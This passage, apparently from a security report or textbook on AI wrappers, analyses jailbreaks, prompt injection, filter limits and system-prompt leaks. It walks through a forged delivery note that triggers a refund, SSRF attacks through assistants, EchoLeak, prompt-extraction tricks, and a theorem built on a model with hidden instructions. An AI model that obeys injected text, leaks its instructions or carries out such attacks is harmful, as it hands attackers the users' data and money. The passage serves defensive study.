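These figures also depend on how researchers decide whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open models. When they matched keywords, they counted 96.0% of attacks written in languages with little training data as successful, but only 2.7% when a language model judged the answers. Keyword matching can mistake a useless or confused answer for a successful attack because the answer contains no standard refusal phrase. Success rates from different studies are therefore a poor way to compare defences, and comparisons within one study that uses the same judge throughout are more reliable.

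### Routes that avoid the layer's rules

Preambles and rewriters belong to a particular product, so another company's product would not automatically include ChatGPT's rules for DALL-E 3 prompts. Developers who used DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's cloud got a different rewriter. According to Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?*, that rewriter's system message steered the model away from public figures, studio characters and several categories of harmful content.

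The two products could therefore treat the same request differently, even though both used DALL-E 3. A safety test of ChatGPT would not show how well the model was protected on Microsoft's service, or vice versa. Text products built on the same model can also differ in this way. If Larkfield's system prompt contains no rule against writing fraudulent emails, the shop depends on the model's training and on any checks the provider runs on API requests.

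Users can also override a rewriter, because it is a language model that reads their text. In its 2024 documentation, Microsoft gave developers a sentence they could add to their requests to ask the rewriter to use the prompt as written. Microsoft presented this as a way to get less added detail and warned that the rewriter might still change some specifics. The documentation did not cover whether the rewriter would still make its safety edits.

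The sentence did not remove all protection, since Microsoft's content filters still checked the rewritten prompt. Microsoft's later documentation omits the sentence and states that the rewriter cannot be turned off. This shows that Microsoft stopped supporting the sentence, but not that the rewriter stopped following such requests. Establishing that would require testing the service before and after the change.

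Some unsafe requests get through a rewriter without containing any instructions to it. In *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting removes much less unsafe content when a user asks for it as text in the image than when the user asks for it directly.

### A theorem about filters outside the model

Better filters might close gaps like these, but *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proved a limit on what a filter can guarantee if it runs much faster than the model it protects.

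Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which anyone can solve, but only by working for a set amount of time. In the classic version, the puzzle's maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, chooses a number r, and asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. The only known general method is to start with r and square t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time.

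With n = 55, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings give the answer 16. The maker knows that 55 is 5 × 11, so they can replace the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, which is 24. Computing 2^24 takes about half as many steps. With large primes and a very large t, the maker can finish in a moment a computation that takes everyone else a long time.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted text together look like random digits. The attacker gives them to a program that writes harmless prompts and needs random digits to choose its words, so the result reads like any other harmless prompt. A specially constructed model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that runs faster than the model doesn't have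 time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell this prompt from an ordinary one.

Stated more exactly, the theorem begins with any program G that produces a sufficiently varied range of harmless prompts. If time-lock puzzles exist, there is a model M′ and a second prompt-writing program G′ such that

- prompts from G′ make M′ produce harmful outputs, and
- no input filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can distinguish prompts from G′ from prompts from G.

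Cryptographers widely believe such puzzles exist, but nobody has proved it. The filter's designers may send test prompts to the model during development, but the filter has no access to the model's weights when it runs.

The theorem concerns a possible model, M′, with a built-in procedure for finding and obeying hidden instructions. Ball and colleagues do not prove that any commercial model works this way. They chose this form because an outside body, such as a regulator, might want a filter that works for every model, including those it can't inspect. One counterexample rules out such a filter. The theorem doesn't rule out a filter that stops most attacks on a particular model, and it doesn't cover an input filter with as much computing time as the model.

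Output filters have a different limit. Ball and colleagues prove that some harmful outputs can escape even a filter that runs for longer than the model. Their proof assumes that judging the harm can take far more computation than the filter or the model can do, as with a business plan whose consequences only emerge later. They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

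A third theorem is the most relevant to rewriters because it covers filters that edit prompts. If a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in text, can survive a given set of edits, then a harmful instruction hidden in the same way would survive them too. No known watermark survives every possible edit, so the theorem may not cover a rewriter that replaces all of the user's wording.

The researchers also tested two small filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts in plain form and between 66% and 88% when they were disguised with simple encodings. ShieldGemma let through 79% of the plain prompts, and most encodings raised that share. These tests measured only the filters, and an encoded request does harm only if the underlying model can decode it. The results show that the weakness used in the proof, a filter that can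 interpret less than the model behind it, also exists in practice.

Ball and colleagues conclude that a safety filter needs access to the model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's. This follows if the filter must be guaranteed to stop every possible attack. Operators may accept weaker protection, because a large filter adds cost and delay to every request, including harmless ones.

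### Gaps in safety training

Safety training has an important advantage over rules in a wrapper because the model keeps it in every product that uses the model. Larkfield's assistant has this training even if the shop's system prompt never mentions safety. But users can also override trained behaviour or mislead the model.

Wang and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, write that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of an answer. Ball and colleagues also list this problem, known as shallow alignment, and cite Qi and colleagues (2024), who trace it to training data. If a model has mainly learned to begin with a refusal, it may comply once an attack gets it past the opening words. Wang and colleagues' results for Huawei's Pangu-Embedded-7B are consistent with this. The most effective of their six attacks was designed to force an agreeable opening, and it reduced safe answers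 from 99.8% to 63.1%.

A single refusal can also give false reassurance. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model that refuses at first can give unsafe answers when asked repeatedly. If a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

People who have a model's weights can weaken its safety training directly. Experiments in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) made models refuse more or less often by adding or subtracting a direction in their internal activity. Further training can also weaken safety, and Wang and colleagues cite research by Qi and colleagues in which even harmless training data did so. Some copies of a downloadable model may therefore lack the original safety training, just as some wrappers lack a preamble.

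Recent measurements suggest that many systems resist known attacks fairly well. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses by 7.57 percentage points compared with the same requests in plain form. The previous version reported 19.8 points. The benchmark's developers caution that a system can seem safe because it failed to decode a disguised request, or because the evaluator failed to understand the response. A more capable system might decode the same request and comply. The 7.57-point result also describes whole systems, so it can't show how much of the resistance comes from training.

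### How much two layers miss together

Since both training and external checks have gaps, operators combine them. The benefit depends on whether the checks miss the same requests. If the first misses a share m₁ of harmful cases, and the second misses a share m₂|₁ of what the first missed, together they miss

m₁ × m₂|₁.

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their failures are independent, the second also misses 10% of what the first missed, so together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If the second misses half of what the first missed, perhaps because the same encoding gets past both, together they miss 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. That is five times as many, even though each check alone still misses 10%.

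OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives enough detail to apply this calculation to a real product. Classifiers can block a request before it reaches the image model. A separate safety model then checks the text and pictures going into the image model, and the finished image. OpenAI tested this system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, both in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and can use tools before it draws. An AI grader decided by consensus over ten judgements which images broke the rules.

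| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Missed by both, if failures were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Missed by both, as measured | 3.9% | 12.5% |

The fifth row is close to the product of the two rows above it. In standard mode, for example, the image check missed 12.7% and the prompt check missed 22.8%, which multiply to 2.9%. The measured figures are only slightly higher, so the failures were fairly close to independent. The image check uses the picture as well as the request, which may help the two checks catch different cases.

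This protection is superficial by the definition above. Without the checks, the standard mode would have delivered 685 forbidden images, and some requests got past both checks. But together the checks caught 96.1% of the 685 images.

The checks caught a smaller share of forbidden images in thinking mode, but that mode was no less safe overall. OpenAI had trained its model to turn harmful requests into safe ones, so thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden images before the checks. The ones it did produce may have been harder to recognise. After all the checks, forbidden images made up 0.87% of the total in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode.

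OpenAI notes that the test prompts don't represent ordinary use, in which far fewer people ask for forbidden images. The results may also overstate the protection against determined attackers, because OpenAI measured how often both checks failed together on a prepared set of prompts, while an attacker can keep changing a request until both checks miss it.

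## How untrusted text takes control of the assembled prompt

A wrapper joins text from several authors with different rights into one prompt. Larkfield can set its refund policy. A customer can ask for a refund but can't change the policy, and her delivery note should only tell the courier where to leave the parcel. The model receives all of this text as one sequence of tokens, so it has to infer from wording, position and role markers which parts are instructions and which are material to read.

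Prompt injection exploits mistakes in that inference. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) attributes the attack to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, because it processes instructions and untrusted data in the same context. The attacker often doesn't know the system prompt or how the wrapper processes its input.

Unlike a jailbreak, which asks for harmful output, an injection can ask for something ordinary, such as a £38 refund. The request is wrong only because the person making it had no right to order the refund. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may therefore do little to stop injections.

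### A refund that nobody at Larkfield approved

Suppose a customer buys a kettle and writes a delivery note that looks like an internal shop memo. In it, the customer claims that a supervisor has inspected the kettle, found it faulty and approved a full refund, and tells the assistant to pay the refund the next time it handles the order. Larkfield's database stores the note like any other. Nothing happens at first, because ordinary software only prints the note on a label.

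A week later, the customer opens the support chat and asks whether the kettle has a guarantee.

1. The wrapper fetches her order, including the note, and puts it in the prompt with her question.
2. The model treats the false memo as an instruction from the shop and outputs a request to run the refund tool for £38.
3. Larkfield's code makes its two checks, on the order's owner and the amount. The request passes both, so the code pays.
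4. The wrapper adds the tool's result to the prompt, and the model writes a reply about the guarantee. The output check finds nobody else's address in the reply, so the website displays it.

Larkfield's code worked as written. The rule that only faulty goods qualify for a refund was in the system prompt, and no code enforced it. But the two checks in step 3 limited the damage, because they would have stopped a refund of £380 or one for a neighbour's order.

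The injection is indirect because it arrived in the order record. In the earlier notation, the customer's message u was harmless and the attack was in the context c.

The same note could do more damage if someone with greater permissions opened the order. Suppose Larkfield's staff use a version of the assistant that can refund any order. A customer's note could then trigger refunds on her friends' orders, using an employee's permissions. The employee would have typed nothing unusual and might never see the note.

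### The first accounts

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples of this weakness in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. In one, he asked GPT-3 to translate text into French, but the text included an instruction to ignore the task and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, and did so again when he added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks.

The next day, software engineer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He traced the problem to how developers built products on GPT-3, by joining a prewritten prompt and the user's input into one string. He also linked to a recent academic paper on the problem, so several people had noticed it at about the same time.

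On 15 September, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users soon hijacked it, getting it to repeat nonsense, reveal its instructions and announce that it would overthrow the president. The bot could only post messages, so the examples Willison collected mostly embarrassed the company.

Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied the attack more systematically that November. They distinguished goal hijacking, where the model prints a phrase chosen by the attacker instead of doing its task, from prompt leaking, where it reveals its instructions. They concluded that even low-skilled attackers could succeed with simple handwritten inputs. According to *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), their tests covered 35 application scenarios built on OpenAI's models. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in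 Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) adds that Perez and Ribeiro found models highly sensitive to delimiters, the characters that separate parts of a prompt.

In these early examples, the attacker typed directly into the product. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They demonstrated it on test applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. Because such products retrieve outside text, an attacker could use that text to attack other people's sessions without access to their accounts.

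### Why the remedy for databases does not carry over

Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases that use the command language SQL. A carelessly written program might build an SQL command by placing a username typed by a visitor between quotation marks in fixed text. If the username contains a quotation mark, the database treats that mark as the end of the name and can run whatever follows as a command. In Willison's example, the injected command deletes the whole table of users.

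Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a question mark in place of the name and supplies the name separately. The database then treats the name only as a value, whatever characters it contains.

Willison wanted GPT-3 to accept instructions and data separately in the same way. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate fields for them, but injections in the data field still worked. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks within a fixed format. Brian Mastenbrook defeated this with text that imitated the end of one entry and the start of the next. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought separate parameters would be extremely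 difficult, if not impossible, to build with the language models of the time.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be completely fixed. In its example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. A database handles commands and values differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the preceding text. Training a model to put instructions first, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

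David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program, like the staff version of Larkfield's assistant, that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker doesn't have. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can only reduce the risk in a language model. When a model can use tools, he advises planning for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them.

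His claim that models make no distinction between instructions and data is too strong as a description of their behaviour, because role markers and training influence which text a model follows. But he is right that neither provides a guarantee. A parameterised query protects against every possible username, including attacks nobody has thought of. Training only makes a model less likely to follow injected text, and developers have to measure how much less likely for each model and use. His argument also depends on how current models work, so a different design could change the conclusion. He writes only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

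David C also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection as companies add language models to most of their applications. SQL injection has been known for nearly 30 years, but attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. It took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

### What a rewriter adds to the risk

A rewriter is a second model that reads untrusted text, so injected text can influence the revised prompt before the underlying model receives anything. In a harmless case, developers could add a sentence to a request asking DALL-E 3's rewriter to leave the prompt unchanged. Willison's post gives a hostile example, in which Marco Buono wrote an input for a model that was supposed to detect injections. The input included a separate message asking the detector to report that there had been no attack,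 and it did.

A rewriter can also do harm without following the injected instruction. Suppose Larkfield adds one that condenses the customer's message and order record into a clear request. In the original prompt, the false memo was on a line labelled "Delivery note". The rewriter might write, "The customer is asking about the guarantee on her kettle, for which a supervisor has approved a refund." This summarises the record fairly well, but it presents the customer's claim as a fact and drops the label that showed where it came from.

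A real approval by a supervisor could lead to the same sentence. The underlying model receives only the revised prompt, so it could not distinguish the real approval from the forged one. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would probably miss the sentence because it contains none.

This risk is inferred from the design rather than measured. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, includes a category for "recursive injection", which spreads between chained models, but the category doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. The other evidence is also indirect. Ye and colleagues found that style influenced how models represented a passage's source more than role markers did, which suggests that losing a label might matter less than programmers would expect. But a rewriter also changes the style, and could make a customer's forged memo read like the rest of the prompt.

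Rewriting could also reduce the risk by leaving out a passage that seems irrelevant or changing the exact wording an attack depends on. Researchers could test this by sending the same injected notes through a wrapper with and without its rewriter and counting the unauthorised refunds.

### Text that satisfies the wrapper's own rule

If the system prompt describes what safe text looks like, an attacker can write text that fits the description instead of giving the model an instruction. Litvak (2026) tested this in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, using phishing emails that contained no prompt injections.

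Litvak tested 11 models, each acting as an email assistant that had to decide by itself whether to follow a link or block it. Each model judged 2,000 emails, half of them phishing, under each of 10 system prompts, giving 220,000 decisions. Gemini 3 Flash generated the emails, and the phishing links came from public lists of malicious addresses. The experiment involved no real inboxes or users.

General instructions had a large effect on email filtering. Models given a prompt that emphasised efficiency let through an average of 55% of phishing emails, compared with 7% when the prompt put security first. But with the security prompt, they also blocked 57% of legitimate emails. GPT-4o-mini let through between under 1% and 97% of phishing emails, depending on the prompt.

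Litvak then tried a more specific rule, checking whether the sender's address and the link used the same domain, such as example.com. GPT-4o-mini had blocked an average of 32.8% of phishing emails under six general prompts. With the domain rule, it blocked 93.7% of them and only 3.8% of legitimate emails.

However, an attacker can register a domain for about $10 a year and use it for both the address and the link. Of the 1,000 phishing emails, 73 had matching domains. The table shows the average share that the 11 models blocked.

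| System prompt | Other phishing emails blocked | Phishing emails with matching domains blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request to classify the email | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| General emphasis on security | 93.1% | 96.6% |
| Domain rule | 84.6% | 43.1% |
| Domain rule with a warning about deceptive content | 92.4% | 46.5% |

The domain rule made the emails with matching domains harder to catch. Models with the simplest prompt caught more of these emails than of the others. With the rule, GPT-4o-mini blocked only 30.1% of them, although the rule had greatly improved its earlier results.

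Litvak also examined the reasons models gave for letting these emails through. Of 457 such responses, 281 were long enough to contain an explanation, and he reports that 98% of those cited the matching domains. This figure is probably too high, because it comes from a keyword search that included general phrases such as "no red flags", and his own breakdown has only 65% citing domain consistency. The difference between the prompts is stronger evidence that the rule caused the failures.

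The rule's low false-alarm rate was also partly due to the choice of test emails. In 98.4% of the legitimate emails, the sender and the link had the same domain, but real colleagues often send links to shared documents or video calls on other sites. When Litvak tried 100 legitimate emails in which the link's domain differed from the sender's, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72.

He also reports that narrow rules can make capable models worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 94.6% of phishing emails under the general prompts but only 75.4% under a narrow one. However, under the general prompts it also blocked 81.2% of legitimate emails. Under the best narrow prompt, it blocked 90.9% of phishing emails and 7.1% of legitimate ones, and d′, a measure of its ability to tell the two apart, rose from roughly 0.7 to 2.8. Much of the apparent decline therefore came from the model becoming less likely to block any email,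 phishing or legitimate, at least on emails like these.

Another prompt kept the domain rule but allowed models to override it if something else looked suspicious. This prompt was usable with GPT-4o-mini, which blocked 76.7% of the emails with matching domains and 8.2% of legitimate emails. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 95.9% of the emails with matching domains, but it also blocked 67.6% of legitimate emails, which made the prompt impractical with that model.

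To test the limits of this prompt, Litvak chose ten emails that had fooled three models and gave them to the same models again. Two models let nine through, and the third let seven. These results are weak evidence of how often the prompt fails, because he chose emails that had already got past it. The models' explanations are more informative. GPT-4o-mini called one attacker's domain "established", although nothing in the email could show how old it was. As with the missing details in an image request, rewording the prompt can't supply a fact the model doesn't have.

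### From the model's output to other software

Wrappers also pass a model's output to databases, browsers and other programs. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes eight kinds of attack that use this path to reach long-known weaknesses in web software. The weakness usually already exists in a program that trusts the model's output, and the model carries the attacker's influence to it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that models can act as intermediaries for older web attacks, and it pairs prompt injection with confused-deputy flaws.

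Five of the eight kinds have documented examples. In one, a chatbot could write its own SQL and had access to every table, so a request in plain English could retrieve all the user records. Parameterised queries are not enough to prevent this, because the attacker influences the command itself as well as the values in it. In another, Johann Rehberger got DeepSeek's chatbot to decode a string into a script that could read a user's login token when the website displayed the reply. In a third, hidden text in a code file could lead a programming assistant to add an extra command when it used a tool for managing Amazon cloud services.

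One shop's chatbot looked up real customers' orders by order number without checking who was asking. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, so security researcher Sumit Shah could ask about other people's orders and receive their email and delivery addresses. The main fault was the lack of an ownership check like the one in Larkfield's refund code. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian classify Shah's requests as prompt injection, but the examples they print are plain questions. They cite Shah's own account and don't report whether anyone else exploited the flaw.

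Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a deliberately vulnerable concert website, for their experiment. Its assistant had one tool, which fetched any web address the model supplied. An administrative interface on the same server accepted requests only from that server, so outsiders couldn't reach it directly but the assistant could. Getting a server to make requests on an attacker's behalf is called server-side request forgery.

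They tested seven models in April 2026. Four attacks, sent directly through the chat, tried to find out which services were running, read private user records, change or delete data, or make a change through an address that returned no visible result. In a fifth attack, an ordinary user asked about a concert, and the assistant read a review containing a false notice that the administrative address was now permitted.

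The table gives the number of successes in ten attempts. The direct attacks used a system prompt without restrictions. For the last column, the system prompt contained a list of permitted addresses and an instruction to refuse all others.

| Model | Find services | Read records | Change data | Change data, no visible result | Planted review, restricted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
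| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same vulnerable website was therefore easy to exploit with some models, while every attempt failed with others. Results could also vary between attacks on the same model. Gemini, for example, never probed for services but made the forbidden data change every time.

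The restricted prompt stopped all the direct attacks on every model. Against the planted review, it reduced gpt-oss-120b's failures from five in ten to none, but Llama's rose from six in ten to all ten. The rise could be due to chance, since a difference that large between two sets of ten would occur about 9% of the time even if the prompt had no effect. Either way, Llama repeatedly let text in a concert review override the website operator's rules.

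The zeros are weaker evidence of safety than they look. If attempts were independent, a model that failed 26% of the time would resist ten in a row about 5% of the time. These attempts were not independent, because all ten took place in one conversation, and Claude's refusals became shorter as the conversation went on. The researchers also didn't refine their attacks for each model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* points out that an attacker needs only one success, so an average success rate can understate the danger. The website had no real users, and nobody was harmed.

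### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an indirect injection could expose data in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used commercial product that answers employees' questions using their emails and their company's documents. An outsider could plant the injection by sending an employee an email. The flaw, called EchoLeak, is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

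The attack began when the employee later asked Copilot a question related to the email's subject. The wrapper could then retrieve the email and place it in the same prompt as confidential material. The injected text led the model to include some of that material in the web address of an image. The employee's browser sent this address to the attacker when it tried to load the image, without the employee having to click on anything.

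Several protections had to fail for this to work. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed the email, whose wording seemed to address its human recipient. Copilot's filter for outside links missed one way of writing them, and the browser allowed the request because it went through a Microsoft service. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

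## How hidden prompts leak and how the layer is tampered with

Larkfield's customers don't see its system prompt and can't check that the shop wrote all of it. An outsider might get the assistant to reveal the prompt, which is called a prompt leak. Someone might also change the prompt or alter the text on its way to or from the model.

### Why a model can repeat its instructions

The system prompt is part of the model's input, so the model can copy from it as it can from a customer's message. Language models copy constantly, because tasks like summarising an email or correcting a program require them to repeat names and phrases from earlier in the prompt. Once a model has written the first few words of a passage in its context, it is very likely to continue with the next word of that passage, so an attacker mainly has to get it to write those first few words.

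Many operators add an instruction not to reveal the prompt. The model receives this instruction in the same sequence as the attacker's request and has to weigh the two. Gakh and Bahsi tested several ways to get the model to follow the attacker's request. An attacker can tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions, put a long run of repeated characters between those instructions and the new request, or misspell the request to get around trained refusals. Asking the model to begin with a phrase of agreement also works, because a refusal is then unlikely to follow. In their document assistant, the tool descriptions came straight after the system prompt, so some attacks could reveal those too.

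To detect leaks, some wrappers hide a marker, called a canary word, in the prompt and search for it in the output. Gakh and Bahsi found that these checks did not work well in two open-source detectors, Vigil and Rebuff. Even a well-built check could miss a reply that translates the prompt or repeats only a part without the marker.

The software around a model can also leak a prompt. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a case in Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations can run themselves. When an ordinary user logged in, their browser requested a list of models, and the server's response included the system prompts that administrators had written. Training the model to keep secrets would not have prevented this leak, because the server sent the prompts without involving the model.

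### The published DALL-E 3 prompt

Users could get ChatGPT's instructions for DALL-E 3 by asking for them. The Decoder published the full text and reported that different accounts received the same version, which would be unlikely if the model were making it up each time. OpenAI had not officially confirmed the text.

Some rules concern format. ChatGPT should translate requests into English, write captions longer than three sentences, and produce no more than four images even if the user wants more. Others apply policy. If a user names an artist who worked within the last 100 years, ChatGPT should replace the name with three adjectives, an artistic movement and a medium. If the user asks about this, it should say that it can't refer to the artist, without mentioning the policy.

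When a request names or hints at real people, ChatGPT is instructed to "silently modify" the description, even if the user has asked for no changes. The rule also covers misspelled names and people ChatGPT doesn't recognise.

The text may also explain why Baum and Villasenor found in 2024 that the rewriter added "diverse" to a request for "a group of rich people" but not to one for "rich people". One of the published rules allows the word only for groups of more than three. OpenAI may have changed the prompt before their test, so the match is only suggestive.

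Publishing the prompt made some evasion easier. For example, readers could learn without experimenting that the rule on real people exempts names that appear only as writing in the picture. But the prompt contained no passwords, and OpenAI's blocklists and image classifiers worked whether or not anyone had read it. The leak therefore probably did little harm to OpenAI's security, while users learned much more about how the company edited their requests.

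### How often real applications leak

Yang and colleagues tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, using leak requests from open-source security communities and sending each request ten times. When they could contact the developer, they asked whether the output matched the real prompt. Otherwise, they counted a leak if at least seven of the ten replies were consistent in content and two researchers independently agreed.

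By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or 89%. The rate ranged from 81.0% on one platform to 93.5% on another.

Consistent replies are weaker evidence than a comparison with the real prompt, because a model could invent much the same plausible description of its role several times. The true rate could therefore be lower than reported. It could also be higher, because the researchers did not count requests that worked only occasionally, and an attacker needs just one success.

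In this sample, at least 80% of the applications with an instruction against disclosure leaked their prompts anyway. About 52% of the leaking applications had such an instruction. The researchers couldn't see how many of the 136 applications that kept their prompts secret also had one, but even if all of them did, about 553 of the 689 applications with the instruction would have leaked.

The leaked prompts differed in how much harm they could do:

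| Content | Share of leaked prompts |
|---|---|
| The application's task and rules | 100% |
| Workflow details, such as how it calls tools | 5.1% |
| Content from private documents | 4.7% |
| Developer's personal details | 2.9% |
| Access secrets, such as API keys | 1.6% |
| Internal rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% |

The 1.6% is about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put a key for the mapping service Amap in the prompt, so anyone who obtained the prompt could use Amap on the developer's account.

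All six platforms acknowledged the researchers' reports. Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, while the others assigned no formal severity.

### Testing ways to keep the prompt hidden

Yang and colleagues also compared defences on three small open models, using 50 system prompts, 200 leak attempts per model and about 5,000 ordinary questions. A language model scored from 1 to 10 how much each leak attempt revealed and how good the ordinary answers were. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B.

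| Defence | Leak score (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction not to reveal the prompt | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| PromptKeeper, which checks the output for leaks | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation, which replaces the prompt's text with trained numbers | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec, which also removes the prompt's text | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA, the researchers' own method | 1.40 | 7.13 |

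Replacing the prompt's text with numbers gives the model little to repeat, but the numbers don't preserve all of the prompt's instructions, so the answers get worse. PromptKeeper reduced leaks much more on the other two models, with scores of about 2.5, but answer quality there was below 4.5.

AREA stands for Attention Re-Anchoring. Attention is the mechanism that gives each earlier token a weight when the model produces the next one. The model first computes a score for each earlier token, and the weight is proportional to e raised to that score. If a token in the instruction against disclosure scores 2 and one in the attacker's request scores 4, the attacker's token gets e², or about 7.4, times as much weight. The instruction's share of their combined attention is

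A_def / (A_def + A_adv),

where A_def is the average weight on the tokens of the defensive instruction and A_adv is the average weight on the tokens of the attacker's request. In this example, the share is 1/(1 + 7.4), or about 12%.

The researchers examined 200,000 combinations of system prompt, defensive instruction and leak request on each model. The defensive instruction tended to receive a smaller share of the model's attention in successful leaks than in failed attempts, starting with the first token of the reply. The researchers call this attention drift.

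AREA adds trained lists of numbers after the defensive instruction, much like Zheng and colleagues' trained safety preamble. The training increases attention to the instruction, makes the model answer leak requests with a set refusal, and keeps other answers mostly unchanged. Because AREA also trains refusals directly, its success doesn't establish that attention drift causes leaks.

In one test, an automated attacker revised its requests over many rounds, and the researchers selected the best attempts by comparing the output with the real prompt. After 90 rounds, the output's similarity to the prompt reached about 0.67, compared with AREA's ordinary result of 0.13. Most of what leaked was paraphrase. The test is a worst case because real attackers can't compare their output with the real prompt.

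AREA also requires access to the model's internals, so it suits platforms that run their own model. In these tests, training took about nine minutes per system prompt on one powerful processor.

### When a leak is a security failure

Yang and colleagues treat the system prompt as valuable intellectual property. A competitor who obtains it can copy an application that took months to refine, and every leaked prompt in their sample revealed enough to make this possible. The loss is commercial, and the leak doesn't by itself let the competitor read anyone's data or spend their money.

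Security specialists tend to worry less about secrecy. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a widely used list of risks for language model applications, advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or a security control. OWASP notes that attackers can work out many of the rules without seeing the prompt, by using the product and observing its answers.

A leak is a security failure if the prompt contains credentials, such as a password or an API key. Anyone who reads them can use them without getting the model to do anything more, as with the Amap key. The developer then has to replace them, and could have prevented the problem by keeping them out of the prompt.

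A leak can also expose a rule that nothing else enforces. OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day. If the bank's payment software enforces the limit, the leak reveals only information the bank could have published. However, a customer who gets the model to ignore the limit can send more if the prompt is the only control. Disclosure makes this attack easier to plan, but the underlying fault is the missing check in the payment software.

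Larkfield's rule that only faulty goods qualify for a refund has the same weakness, because no code enforces it. A customer who reads the prompt learns to claim that the goods were faulty, although most customers could guess this.

Other leaks help an attacker find a separate weakness. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in the programming assistant Windsurf, whose leaked instructions revealed a poorly protected tool for reading web addresses. Attackers could use it to extract configuration files, which often contain passwords. Hiding the prompt would slow an attacker down but leave the tool poorly protected. A few other leaked prompts listed a platform's rules for resisting attacks, which also helps attackers find weaknesses.

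### An employee's edit to Grok

Changing a system prompt can do more damage than reading it, because a wrapper uses the same one for every request. An edit takes effect with the next request, without training the model or requiring users to install anything.

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers posts on the social network X. Someone modified its prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to a company statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then repeatedly steered conversations towards claims of "white genocide" in South Africa.

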